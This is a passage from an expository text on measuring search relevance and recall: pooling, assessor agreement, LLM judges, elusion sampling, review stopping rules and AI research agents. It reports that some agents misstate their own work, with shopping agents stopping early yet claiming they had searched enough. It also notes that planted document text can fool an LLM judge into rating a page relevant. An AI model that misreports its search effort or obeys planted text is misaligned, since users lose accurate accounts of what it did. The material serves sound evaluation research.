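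Gordon and Lenk challenged the principle in 1991. By Mizzaro's account, they found it advisable only under three conditions:

- The system's scores are the actual probabilities of relevance.
- The system knows these probabilities exactly, and not just as a range.
- The user's judgments of different documents are independent of each other.

Errors in a search system's probabilities don't matter if the documents are still in the right order. A system that overstates every probability by a tenth produces the same list, but if it overstates only the probabilities of long documents, it ranks those documents too high.

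The second condition fails when the system has more evidence about some documents than about others. Two pages may both have an estimated probability of 0.5, one because about half of the thousands of people who saw it clicked on it, and the other because the system has almost no data on it. The principle ranks them equally, although showing the second would give the system much more information.

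Independence fails whenever a request has more than one meaning. Suppose that 60 percent of people who type "salsa" want a recipe and 40 percent want a dance class, and that any page of the right kind will do. Each recipe page has a 0.6 probability of being relevant and each dance page 0.4, so ranking by probability fills all ten places with recipes. The expected number of relevant pages is then 6, but 40 percent of people get nothing useful. Swapping one recipe for a dance page lowers the expected number to 5.8 and gives everybody at least one useful page.

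The formula is still correct in this example, because ten recipes give the highest expected number of relevant pages. But someone who needs only one page does not benefit from the other nine, so the number of relevant pages is the wrong thing to maximize.

### Judging a whole collection or only a pool

People who build search systems need relevance judgments to find out which works better. Cleverdon (1991) traces the need for better indexing to 1946, when wartime secrecy was lifted and librarians had to make large numbers of scientific and technical reports accessible. New indexing methods soon competed with the traditional ones, and Cleverdon tested them at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England.

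In the first Cranfield tests, people wrote each question with one paper from the collection in mind, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. In the second, Saracevic explains, researchers who had recently published aeronautics papers supplied the questions behind their research and judged which other papers were relevant, after students did some of the screening. The collection had only 1,400 papers, so people could check all of them for each question.

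Judging every document for every question is a lot of work even in a small collection. In a 1968 test by Lesk and Salton, eight people judged all 1,268 abstracts in a collection for 48 questions, a total of more than 60,000 judgments. A typical TREC collection of the 1990s had about half a million documents and 50 topics. At ten judgments a minute, judging every document for every topic would have taken one person about 20 years of full-time work.

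TREC uses pooling, in which each competing system submits a ranked list for each topic. The organizers take the top documents from every list, often the top 100, remove the duplicates and give the rest to an assessor. If 40 systems take part, the assessor judges at most 4,000 documents per topic, or less than 1 percent of the collection. The scoring treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

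Pooling works well if the systems make different mistakes, because each can find documents the others miss. A document that they all rank low never reaches the assessor. Justin Zobel analyzed TREC results in 1998 and concluded that comparisons between systems appeared reliable but that recall figures were too high, because the pools had probably missed many relevant documents.

A new kind of system can also get too low a score on an old test. Suppose it returns ten documents, and the original assessor judged four of them relevant and two irrelevant but never saw the other four. Its official precision is 40 percent because unjudged documents count as irrelevant, but the true figure could be as high as 80 percent. An embedding system that finds the historian's article about the burst river banks might get no credit for it if the pool came entirely from systems that match words.

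### When assessors disagree

Even a fully judged collection records only the opinions of the people who judged it. The first recorded test of retrieval systems, in the early 1950s, collapsed because the judges disagreed. Saracevic reports that two organizations with rival indexing methods each searched the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests and judged the results. One counted 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998, but the two sets were largely different. After reconsidering each other's choices, the two groups still agreed on only 30.9 percent.

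The lesson researchers drew, in Saracevic's words, was "Never, ever use more than a single judge". Using one judge makes a test easier to run, but a second judge might have chosen differently.

Agreement figures are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the formula. Suppose two assessors each mark 50 of 1,000 documents as relevant and have 25 of them in common. They agree on those 25 and on the 925 that neither marked, so they agree on 95 percent of all documents. But they share only 25 of the 75 documents that at least one of them marked, an overlap of 33 percent. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

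$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.95 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.47$$

Overlap is usually the most informative measure of agreement for a searcher, because most documents are obviously irrelevant and easy to agree on. Grossman and Cormack estimated 65 percent recall and precision between two experts, which corresponds to an overlap of about 48 percent.

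Saracevic found that the overlap between different groups' relevance judgments tends to be around 30 percent, though experts under laboratory conditions can reach 80 percent or more. In a 1967 study of documents on diabetes, agreement was 58 percent among medical researchers and 40 percent among medical librarians who did not do searches. Adding a third judge lowers the overlap further. The lowest figure in the review, 3.5 percent, comes from a study of three groups searching MEDLINE. It includes only the relevant articles that all three groups retrieved, so it partly measures differences in how they searched.

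In 2002, Sormunen had nine students rejudge 5,271 TREC documents. They rejected 25 percent of the documents that TREC's assessors had marked relevant and considered another 36 percent only marginally relevant. They accepted 1 percent of those that the assessors had rejected. Most of the disagreement was therefore about where to set the threshold for relevance among documents that at least one person found somewhat useful.

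Search systems can rank in the same order even when judges disagree substantially about which documents are relevant. Lesk and Salton collected a second set of judgments from people who had not asked the questions, and it overlapped with the first set by only 30 percent. Three search methods still finished in the same order with either set. In 1970, Cleverdon had three experts rejudge the results for 42 of the Cranfield questions. The new rankings of 19 indexing methods had correlations of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94 with the original ranking.

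Averaging explains much of this stability. Suppose one system is really 5 points better than another, and an assessor's quirks add a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points to the difference on each request. If the errors follow a bell curve, the better system scores higher on a single request only about 60 percent of the time. Over 50 requests, the standard deviation of the average error shrinks to $20/\sqrt{50}$, or about 2.8 points, and the better system scores higher on average about 96 percent of the time.

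A company choosing between two systems can therefore rely on imperfect judgments, but for a person making a single request, the errors do not average out. Averaging also does not remove an error that favors the same system on every request, which is the main worry when the assessor is a language model.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge far more documents than people can. If each judgment cost a hundredth of a cent, judging all 100,000 articles in the historian's archive would cost $10, so the number of documents would no longer be much of an obstacle. Judging 100 billion web pages would cost $10 million per request.

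Several studies, some of them summarized in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), have found that language models judge relevance about as well as trained people do. Thomas and colleagues found that a model's labels were comparable with those of TREC's assessors and substantially better than those of crowd workers. Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA, an open tool that uses language models to judge relevance, and found that its judgments ranked search systems in much the same order as the reference judgments did, though the match was weaker on individual topics.

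In earlier tests in Brazilian Portuguese, model and human judgments led to similar rankings of systems on nDCG, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top, but not on precision or recall in the top ten.

*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites agreement between model-based and human-based rankings of 0.8 or higher on Kendall's tau. This measure takes every pair of systems and compares the number of pairs in the same order with the number in the opposite order:

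$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.8 means 171 pairs are in the same order and 19 are reversed. This is good agreement overall, but the reversed pairs may include the two best systems, which often have similar scores and are the ones a buyer most wants to compare.

*NormasTCU* (2026), another test in Brazilian Portuguese, checks individual judgments as well as rankings of systems. Earlier work had found that the choice of model and the instructions can both change the verdict, so the researchers had several combinations of the two judge the full set of documents. They measured how often a model's grade fell within the range of the human grades and whether its grades were too high or too low on average. They also measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalizes large differences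 more than small ones.

Models are often more consistent than people when they repeat a judgment, according to research cited in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025). That makes tests easier to repeat, but a model that takes "wire warp" to be about fencing may do so every time, so asking it again would not reveal the mistake.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines overrating, which becomes a serious problem when a model judges a whole collection. Suppose a model accepts all 200 useful articles in the historian's archive but also accepts 5 percent of the other 99,800. It returns 5,190 articles, fewer than 4 percent of them useful. If it accepts only 0.5 percent of the others, it returns about 700, and 29 percent are useful. The historian could read 700 articles, but would still have to do much of the judging.

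A document's text can also mislead a model. *LLMs Can Be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas, Scholer and Sanderson, 2024) imitates such text in its subtitle, "Best Café near Me; This Paper Is Perfectly Relevant".

### Whether a model can fairly judge other models

Many search systems now use language models to rank documents, so using a language model to grade them may be circular. Suppose the judge is right about 80 percent of documents. A search system that uses the same model and copies its verdicts is also right 80 percent of the time, but the judge gives it a perfect score. A better system is right 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

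$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

The better system scores 74 percent and loses to the copy. More test requests would only make the wrong result look more certain.

One reply is that researchers can check the model's judgments against people's and choose a model unrelated to the systems they are testing. Human assessors are also imperfect, and they usually judge on behalf of the person who made the request. It would be unfair to expect a model to agree with one assessor more closely than a second assessor would.

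This is a good answer when the judge and the systems are unrelated, because the judge's mistakes are less likely to favor one of them. It is weaker when they share a model or have similar training. A judge may have agreed closely with people when judging older systems and still favor a new one that makes the same mistakes as the judge. *LLMs as Assessors* also reports the objection that models often miss fine distinctions that people notice, and good systems may differ mainly in how they handle those distinctions.

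*LLMs as Assessors* describes a compromise in which the model judges the documents it is confident about and people judge the rest. This could save most of the human work, but it would leave the model's confident mistakes in place unless people also checked a random sample of its confident judgments.

A model can also allow for what a reader already knows, if the reader tells it. Choosing documents that work well together is harder. The historian's archive contains about 5 billion pairs of articles, and judging them all would cost $500,000, even at a hundredth of a cent per judgment. Judging only the pairs among the 200 articles found useful on their own would cost about $2, but this would miss any two articles that are useful only together.

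## Estimating how much a search has missed

To learn how many useful articles the historian's search missed, someone has to look at articles it did not return. Reading all of them would take too long, but a random sample can show roughly how many are useful, much as a poll of a few thousand voters can show how millions will vote.

Checking the returned documents more carefully cannot replace this sample, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Two archives could give the historian identical results even if none of the unreturned articles is relevant in one and all of them are relevant in the other. The historian makes the same judgments in both, so any method that uses only those judgments gives the same answer for both. To be right about the second archive, that answer must allow for every unreturned article being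 relevant. The historian may have good reason to think this absurd, but that reason must come from something other than the judged results.

### The elusion test

Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, proposed a measure called elusion for lawyers who have to find the documents relevant to a lawsuit. Elusion is the proportion of unreturned documents that are relevant. For example, if a search returns 50,000 of a company's 1,000,000 documents, elusion is the proportion of the other 950,000 that are relevant.

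1. Reviewers read the 50,000 returned documents and find that 40,000 are relevant.
2. They draw 2,000 documents at random from the other 950,000, read them and find 10 relevant ones. The estimated elusion is 10/2,000, or 0.5 percent.
3. They apply this rate to everything left behind. 0.5 percent of 950,000 is 4,750 missed documents.
4. They divide the relevant documents found by the estimated total:

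$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{40{,}000}{40{,}000 + 4{,}750} \approx 89\%$$

A different random sample might have held 6 relevant documents, or 15, so the true elusion could be lower or higher than the estimate. The upper limit is the elusion at which a sample would have only a 2.5 percent chance of containing 10 or fewer relevant documents. This is about 0.92 percent, or 8,700 missed documents. The lower limit, at which a sample would have only a 2.5 percent chance of containing 10 or more, is about 0.24 percent, or 2,300 missed documents. The 95 percent interval for recall therefore runs from roughly 82 to 95 percent.

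A search can have low elusion and still have low recall. If the search had found only 1,000 relevant documents instead of 40,000, estimated recall from the same sample would be 1,000/5,750, or 17 percent.

Reviewers who have not read everything a search returned can estimate its recall by sampling both the results and the text it left out. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a search returns 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers read 500 of the returned sentences and find 100 relevant, then read 300 of the 70,000 left out and find none relevant. They can then be 95 percent confident that the search found at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853, which means recall is at least 85 percent. If one of the 300 had been relevant, the upper limit on missed sentences would have risen to 1,287 and the lower limit on recall would have fallen to 79 percent.

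### When relevant documents are rare

A sample with no relevant documents in it is good news, but it still leaves room for many. If a share $p$ of the unreturned documents is relevant, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is about $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest share that the sample leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a sample of 3,000 contains no relevant documents, the limit is 0.1 percent, which is still about 950 of the company's 950,000 unreturned documents.

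If a search found 40,000 relevant documents, missing up to 950 more hardly matters, since recall would still be at least 97.7 percent. But if it found only 100, the same number of possible misses means recall could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. A lawyer looking for a handful of decisive letters faces the second case, and 3,000 documents is already a lot to read.

Without extra assumptions about the documents, no sampling method can do much better than a simple random sample. To rule out 100 or more missed documents among the 950,000 unreturned ones with 95 percent confidence, reviewers need a random sample of about 28,000 that contains no relevant documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of documents that reviewers must check under any method that works for every possible collection, including methods that choose each document based on those already checked. For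 the same reliability as the random sample, that minimum is about 9,000 here. In general, the number of documents to check grows in proportion to the number of unreturned documents divided by the number of misses one wants to rule out.

Blair and Maron's targeted samples turned up many missed documents, but they could not set an upper limit on the number elsewhere.

Roitblat suggested using elusion as a pass-or-fail test, as factories do when they inspect a batch of goods. The reviewers choose a maximum elusion, say 2 percent, and a confidence level, say 98 percent, which require a sample of about 200 documents. If they find one relevant document in the sample, they widen the search to catch documents like it and draw a new sample, repeating this until a sample contains none.

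The sample size does not depend on the size of the collection, so the test takes little work even when the collection is large. For the same reason, a pass is less reassuring in a large collection. Two percent of 950,000 is 19,000 documents, so the company's search could pass with a recall of only 68 percent.

Repeating the test also gives a poor search several chances to pass by luck. If elusion stays at 2 percent because the revisions do not help, a single sample of 200 passes about 1.8 percent of the time, but at least one of ten samples passes about 16 percent of the time. Roitblat acknowledges a small added error and suggests a higher confidence level to compensate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari set a stricter rule. Reviewers must fix the search and the test before they look at the sample, and they cannot certify a search with judgments that helped to improve it.

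### Misleading claims about recall

Grossman and Cormack accuse companies that sell legal search software of exaggerating what samples can show. The companies often promise a margin of error of 5 points from a sample of 385 documents, or 2 points from 2,400. Those margins apply to estimates of how many of all the documents are relevant, as a percentage. An estimate of recall, the percentage of relevant documents that the search found, uses only the relevant documents in the sample. There are far fewer of those, so the margin of error is larger.

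About 4.5 percent of the documents in the company's collection are relevant. A random sample of 385 documents would contain about 17 relevant ones, so the margin of error on recall would be about 15 percentage points. A sample of 2,400 would reduce it to about 6 points. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the sample needs to contain roughly 385 relevant documents. Finding that many would require randomly sampling about 8,600 documents here, or 77,000 if only 0.5 percent of the collection were relevant.

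Grossman and Cormack also object to reviewers knowing how a document was classified before they judge it. They compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. A reviewer who knows that a document comes from the discarded pile may expect it to be irrelevant, and a lawyer whose side wants to finish may want it to be irrelevant. No calculation can put a limit on the resulting error. Blind judging, as in the Blair and Maron study, avoids it.

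Honest mistakes also distort the estimate, especially when relevant documents are rare. If the reviewers recognize only 80 percent of the relevant documents in the sample, the estimate of 4,750 missed documents should be about 5,900. But if they wrongly accept one irrelevant document in 200, they would find 10 "relevant" documents in a sample of 2,000 that contained none. They could catch this error by rereading those 10, but to find relevant documents they had overlooked, they would have to reread the other 1,990.

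An accurate recall figure can also mislead if it covers only one stage of a search, as in the earlier lawsuit example. The company's elusion test avoids this problem only if the 950,000 documents include every document rejected at any stage.

### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and counting the marked fish in a second catch. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) applies this method to two people who search separately for the same papers.

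Suppose the first person finds 80 relevant papers and the second finds 60, with 40 in common. The second person found 40 of the first person's 80, or half. If that person also found half of all the relevant papers, there must be 120 in all:

$$N \approx \frac{N_A N_B}{N_{AB}} = \frac{80 \times 60}{40} = 120$$

Together they found 100 different papers (80 + 60 − 40), so about 20 are missing. This estimate doesn't require a sample, or even a list, of the papers that neither person retrieved.

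Webster and Kemp point out that the simple formula gives no idea of its own accuracy. They derive the average number of missed papers, assuming that every possible total was equally likely beforehand:

$$\text{average missed} = \frac{(N_A - N_{AB} + 1)(N_B - N_{AB} + 1)}{N_{AB} - 2}$$

This gives about 23 for the example, with a standard deviation of about 9. The estimate is very uncertain when the numbers are small. If the two had found 10 and 8 papers with 4 in common, the simple formula would give 6 missed papers, while the average would be 17.5, with a standard deviation of 23.

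The larger problem is that both formulas assume every paper is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 200 relevant papers. Half use the usual terms, and each person has an 80 percent chance of finding any one of them. The other half use unusual terms, and the chance is 10 percent. Each person then finds about 90 papers, and they have about 65 in common. The formula gives a total of 125, which suggests that they missed about 10 papers, but they missed 85. The estimate is too low because both people had trouble with the same papers, even though they searched independently. In the Blair and Maron study, two separate searches for "accident" would have missed the same letters.

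The formula can also exaggerate how much is missing. If one person searches mainly French journals and the other mainly English ones, they will find few papers in common, and the estimate will be too high. Searches by similar methods are more likely to miss the same documents, so the estimate is best read as the number of documents that searches of this kind could find.

Even so, it may be better than stopping on a gut feeling, which is what most researchers do according to *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (Loe and Jensen, 2015). Some clinical researchers already use the overlap to decide when their reading is complete.

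### Deciding when to stop a machine-assisted review

Lawyers and medical reviewers now often read documents in an order that a program chooses. They mark a few documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the program learns from these decisions, proposes the documents it rates highest, and keeps learning as they mark more. Lawyers call this technology-assisted review. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) reports that in tests on medical abstracts, the best programs put all the relevant documents within the first 5 to 40 percent of the collection. But the relevant documents in those tests were already known, while reviewers in a real review don't know when they have found the last one.

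Bron and colleagues describe many rules for stopping, including these:

| Rule | Reviewers stop when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run of irrelevant documents | The last 50 or 200 documents were all irrelevant | Often gives low recall or saves little work |
| Initial sample | They have found as many relevant documents as a random sample at the start predicted | If the prediction is slightly too high, they may have to read everything |
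| Knee | Relevant documents turn up at a sixth of the earlier rate or less (the threshold after 150 finds) | Has no statistical guarantee |
| Target | The program has led them to all 10 relevant documents from an earlier random sample | Finding the first 10 is slow when relevant documents are rare |
| Statistical test | The few recent finds would be very unlikely if recall were below a target such as 95 percent | Can require a lot of extra reading |

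The target rule hides the ten documents from the program, so they act as a random sample of the relevant documents. For the review to stop before finding 70 percent of the relevant documents, all ten would have to be among those already found. The chance of this is at most $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 percent.

The same reasoning explains a result in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), that a random sample of 14 relevant documents is enough to show at least 80 percent recall with 95 percent confidence. If recall were only 80 percent, the chance that the program had found all 14 would be $0.8^{14}$, or 4.4 percent. With 13 documents the chance would be 5.5 percent, just over the 5 percent allowed. Reviewers who wait for all 14 will usually go well past the goal, to a recall of 93 percent on average. With a larger sample, they can stop before the program has found every document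 in it, so they come closer to 80 percent and read less. Whether the extra reading is wasted depends on how serious it would be to miss a document.

The statistical test works much like the elusion test. Suppose reviewers have found 950 relevant documents, want 95 percent recall and have 10,000 documents left to review. If recall were below 95 percent, at least 51 relevant documents would remain. Reviewers can rule this out with 95 percent confidence if they read about 570 of the 10,000 at random and find no relevant ones. One version of the test treats the last documents the program proposed as if they were a random sample, so reviewers don't have to draw a separate one. This version should be cautious as long as the program picks relevant documents more often than chance would.

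Bron and colleagues propose a rule based on the overlap between the documents that several models suggest. It uses a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which estimates that at least $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ relevant documents remain to be found, where $f_1$ is the number of relevant documents that only one model found and $f_2$ is the number that exactly two found. If $f_1$ is 30 and $f_2$ is 45, the estimate is 10. The rule did well in simulations on several collections, but models that learn from the same decisions may well miss the same documents, as two people can.

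Grossman and Cormack doubt that anybody should use a recall estimate to decide when to stop. They argue that scientists devised recall to compare search methods, much as doctors use survival rates to compare treatments. A doctor treating one patient picks a treatment that has worked in trials and completes it. Likewise, lawyers should pick a method that has done well in published experiments, and use a sample to catch a major failure. An estimate of 80 percent recall also doesn't show whether further reading would find enough to justify the effort.

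Elusion gives a partial answer to this last point. If elusion is 0.5 percent, a reviewer who kept reading at random would find one relevant document in every 200. Reading in the program's order should find them faster at first, and the reviewers can judge how much faster from their most recent finds. The other argument is strongest for small cases, where a precise estimate could take more work than the review. In a case with a million documents, a sample of 2,000 adds little work. A method's good record elsewhere also cannot show that this team used it well.

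### Recall with language models

In June 2026, Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave reported that a language model had found more relevant documents than an older review process. They used 45,004 documents from lawsuits over opioids. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and marked 73 as relevant. The language model, a product called aiR, had found 87.7 percent of the 73 (95 percent interval: 77.9 to 94.2). The older process, in which contract lawyers worked with a learning program called RAL, had found 64.4 percent (52.3 to 75.3).

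Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed the data and call the comparison unfair. A document counted for the older process only if the program picked it and a contract lawyer then approved it. A document counted for the language model as soon as the model picked it. The contract lawyers rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no program could have scored much better with them as a filter. Treating both tools alike reverses the result:

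| What counts as found | Recall of aiR | Recall of RAL |
|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Documents that the tool picked and a lawyer approved | 59.5% | 64% |
| All documents that the tool picked | 88% | 97.2% |

The 97.2 percent is less impressive than it looks because RAL picked 34,409 documents, more than three quarters of the collection. The language model picked far fewer, though only 28.6 percent of them were relevant. Cormack and Grossman also tested their own learning method, trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, and it roughly matched the language model. They have an interest in this result, as Redgrave's lawyers may have in theirs, but the correction to the comparison does not depend on how Cormack and Grossman's method performed.

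On another measure, overlap with the expert's selection, the language model scored 42 percent on its stricter setting, compared with 32 percent for the contract lawyers. All these results come from a single lawsuit, with one expert and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The opioid cases were also so widely reported that the model's training data may have included information about them, an advantage it would not have with an obscure dispute.

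Medical reviewers face the same question when they use a model to select which studies to read. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends that they first test the model on a random sample from their own review and report all its right and wrong decisions, including the "lost evidence", the relevant studies that it rejected. They should decide beforehand how much lost evidence they can accept, because a tolerable loss in one review may be dangerous in another. If the model cannot stay within that limit and better instructions seem unlikely to help, people should screen the studies instead.

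### Why web users cannot run these tests

An elusion test needs a fixed collection and a way to pick any unreturned document at random. A law firm has both, since it holds the files and can number them, and so does a company whose chatbot answers questions from its own manuals. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest that such a company draw random pairs of a question and a passage the system did not return for that question, and check whether the passage contained evidence the answer needed.

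A person searching the web has no list of the pages that the search engine left out. Looking through later pages of results helps only up to a point, because the results end after a few hundred entries, all selected by the same engine. The index also changes from day to day, so an estimate of how much a search missed may be wrong a month later.

Google could draw a random sample from its own index, but relevant pages are extremely rare. To rule out 1,000 or more missed pages among 100 billion, it would need to find none in a sample of about 300 million. Judging that sample with a language model, at a hundredth of a cent per page, would cost $30,000 per request. If the model wrongly marked one page in a thousand as relevant, people would have to check about 300,000 irrelevant pages. The sample would also exclude pages that Google has not indexed.

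Comparing two searches is the one method a web user can try. Someone who finds 20 useful pages with Google and 20 with Bing, with only 5 pages in both sets, has good reason to think there are many more. If 18 pages were in both sets, the user would have much less reason to think few remain, because both engines may favor popular pages and rank obscure ones too low for anyone to see.

### A completeness score from the results alone

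Khanna's "information completeness" score needs no sample because it compares the results a person has viewed with the full list the search engine will show. Pages missing from that list cannot lower the score, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no calculation from the results alone can put a limit on how many are missing.

The score can even rise when information disappears. Suppose a search returns 100 pages, 50 that support a government and 50 that criticize it, and the embeddings of the two groups are at right angles. If each group's pages are identical, the weights are equal and the first ten results all support the government, the score for those ten is

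$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{50^2 + 50^2}} \approx 0.71$$

If the government has the critical pages removed from the index, the list contains only supportive pages and gets a perfect score of 1, even though the user can no longer see half of the debate.

Khanna found lower scores in countries with less press freedom, using Google results for popular searches in 48 countries over a year. Measured against the top 100 results, the first page scored about 0.62 in North America and 0.25 in the Middle East and North Africa. The link with press freedom remained after adjusting for region, population and income, though Khanna notes that it does not show cause. In some countries, the engine may be pushing unwelcome pages down the list. The score can detect this, but not the outright removal of pages. Differences between languages, or in how well the embeddings represent them, might also explain part of the gap.

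The score seems to make people look further. Khanna had 876 Americans search for 30 minutes on five political topics, such as immigration and gun laws, and showed the score to about half of them. On average, the lowest result clicked by those who saw the score was about six places further down than in the other group. They also became 0.21 standard deviations less resistant to facts that contradict their beliefs, though their overall open-mindedness did not clearly change.

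Everyone in the first group saw a score, so the experiment cannot show whether the score's accuracy mattered. Any number that reminded people of the unread results might have worked as well. A high score could also falsely reassure a searcher, as the invented chart did in Hoenkamp and Van Vugt's study. Khanna acknowledges that participants may not have fully understood what the score measured. A label such as "similarity to the full list of results" would be less likely to mislead them.

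## AI agents that search and read on the user's behalf

An AI research agent takes a question, searches for documents, reads some of them and writes a report. It can open far more pages than most people would have the patience for, so it may well find more of the relevant documents. But it also decides what to search for, what to open and when to stop, and its report may include little about those decisions. Users may therefore not know even which documents it opened, which they would know if they had searched by hand.

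### From a question to a report

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examine three freely available research systems. Each divides the work among several AI agents with different roles, roughly as follows:

1. A planner, or the agent in charge, breaks the question into parts and outlines the report. In one of the systems, this happens before any search.
2. A searcher sends requests to a search engine and condenses the pages that come back into summaries and extracts.
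3. A researcher turns the summaries and extracts into notes with citations.
4. The agent in charge, called the orchestrator, assembles the notes into a report and edits it.

Research agents often repeat the middle steps, because what they read raises new questions.

An agent can miss relevant material when it plans its searches, chooses which articles to open, or takes notes. Suppose the historian asks an agent for an account of the flood. If the agent's plan covers the cause, the deaths and the repairs but not the warnings, it never searches for articles about the warnings. A search for "flood damage" may return 40 articles, of which the agent opens the 12 with the most promising headlines. One of those 12 may report that the mayor denied any danger, but if the agent leaves this out of its notes, the historian won't read about it. The agent also misses any relevant documents that the search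 engine doesn't return.

In *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), seven language models acting as research agents on a fixed copy of English Wikipedia opened only a minority of the pages they found. They averaged 10 to 12 searches per question, which returned 55 to 119 different pages. They opened pages 9 to 30 times, possibly including repeat visits, so they saw the full text of at most 17 to 41 percent of those pages. Their finished reports contained 8 to 20 valid citations.

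### How much of what an agent finds reaches its report

DRBench Pro measures how much knowledge about a topic a report contains. Each test starts from a Wikipedia article, such as the one on roguelikes, a type of video game. Huang and colleagues follow links up to three steps away from that article to build a tree of related articles. They select ten branches and have a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, write a natural research question about the themes in those branches. The model also writes a checklist with one item for each link, which comes to about 306 items on average. One item for roguelikes is whether the report identifies the 1980 game *Rogue* as the forerunner of the genre.

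The agent receives only the question. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checks the agent's report against a checklist. The 144 questions cover 24 subject areas and have 44,102 checklist items in all.

The scoring separates breadth, which is how many branches a report covers, from depth, which is how far it follows a branch. Let $x$ be 1 if the report covers an item and 0 if it doesn't. For an item with nothing below it in the tree, breadth $B$ and depth $D$ both equal $x$. For any other item,

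$$B = 0.6x + 0.4\bar{B}, \qquad D = 0.25x + 0.75\,d\,(0.75 + 0.25x)$$

Here $\bar{B}$ is the average breadth of the items directly below, and $d$ is a weighted average of their depths, in which each item has twice the weight of the next-best-covered one. The whole report's breadth, $B$, is the plain average over the ten branches, its depth, $D$, is the weighted average, and its overall score is $\sqrt{BD}$.

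Suppose the item on *Rogue* has only two items below it, one about the rule that a dead character stays dead and one about *Hack*, a later game that *Rogue* inspired. A report that covers *Rogue* and the rule but not *Hack* gets a breadth of 0.8 and a depth of 0.75 for this part of the tree. If it covers only the rule, breadth falls to 0.2 and depth to about 0.38, because the report omits *Rogue*, which connects the rule to the topic.

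The best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5 with web search, scored 57 percent overall, and the weakest scored 32 percent. These scores differ from recall as a user would judge it, because four fifths of the checklist items concern articles three links away from the starting point, and a user might not mind their absence. The benchmark may also favor Claude, because a Claude model wrote the questions and the checklists. When Huang and colleagues had a different company's model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten of the tests, Claude Opus 5 still came first among four agents, but its lead over the next best shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points. Experts read 72 of the reports, and their rankings for overall quality were similar to the rankings by score, with an average correlation of 0.83.

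For 24 of the questions, Huang and colleagues also applied the checklist to the material that each of the seven models retrieved, and then to its report. The last three columns of the table show how many checklist items in the retrieved material were still in the report.

| Model | Breadth of retrieved material | All items kept | Items one link away kept | Items three links away kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
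| Qwen3.8 Max | 49% | 65.6% | 88% | 46% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 56.7% | 79% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49% | 56.5% | 90% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43% | 53.7% | 75% | 34% |
| GLM 5.2 | 55% | 52.0% | 84% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44% | 50.7% | 67% | 23% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 53% | 36.4% | 66% | 16% |

Overall, 47 percent of the items that the models retrieved did not appear in full in their reports. The models kept most of the facts closest to the topic and dropped most of the distant ones. Models that retrieved more did not necessarily report more. Qwen3.7 Plus, for example, retrieved about as much as MiniMax M3 but reported far less of it. The comparison treats retrieval as a single stage, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from pages that the agent found but never opened.

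Leaving facts out is not necessarily a mistake, because the reports averaged between 630 and 2,300 words, and no report of that length could contain hundreds of facts and still be readable. When Huang and colleagues asked all seven models for 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max had to cut its reports by almost half, and its overall score fell from 49 to 43 percent. Length doesn't fully explain the omissions, since Gemma 4 31B wrote shorter reports than Qwen3.7 Plus but kept a larger share of what it had found. Facts lost at this stage are the easiest for a user to recover, because the agent already has them and can provide its notes.

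Documents the agent never retrieved are harder to recover. More searching may help. When Huang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash with different research software, it made about 134 searches per question instead of 10, and its overall score rose from 45 to 57 percent. But this version also searched the live web and wrote reports five times as long, so the extra searches may not account for the whole gain. On a question about the restaurant chain Horn & Hardart, GLM 5.2 retrieved 112 pages and scored 29 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Flash retrieved 43 pages and scored 46 percent. A user can therefore infer little from the number of pages alone about how much of the subject an agent covered.

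### Stopping too soon

An agent's statement that it has searched enough is also unreliable. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents that shop on a user's behalf. In a hard version of the test, the best product is deep in 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed this version 50 times, each time stopping on the first page and buying a product that met the user's requirements but was not the best available. Across the tests, agents that succeeded generally searched more widely than those that failed, but both often said they had searched enough.

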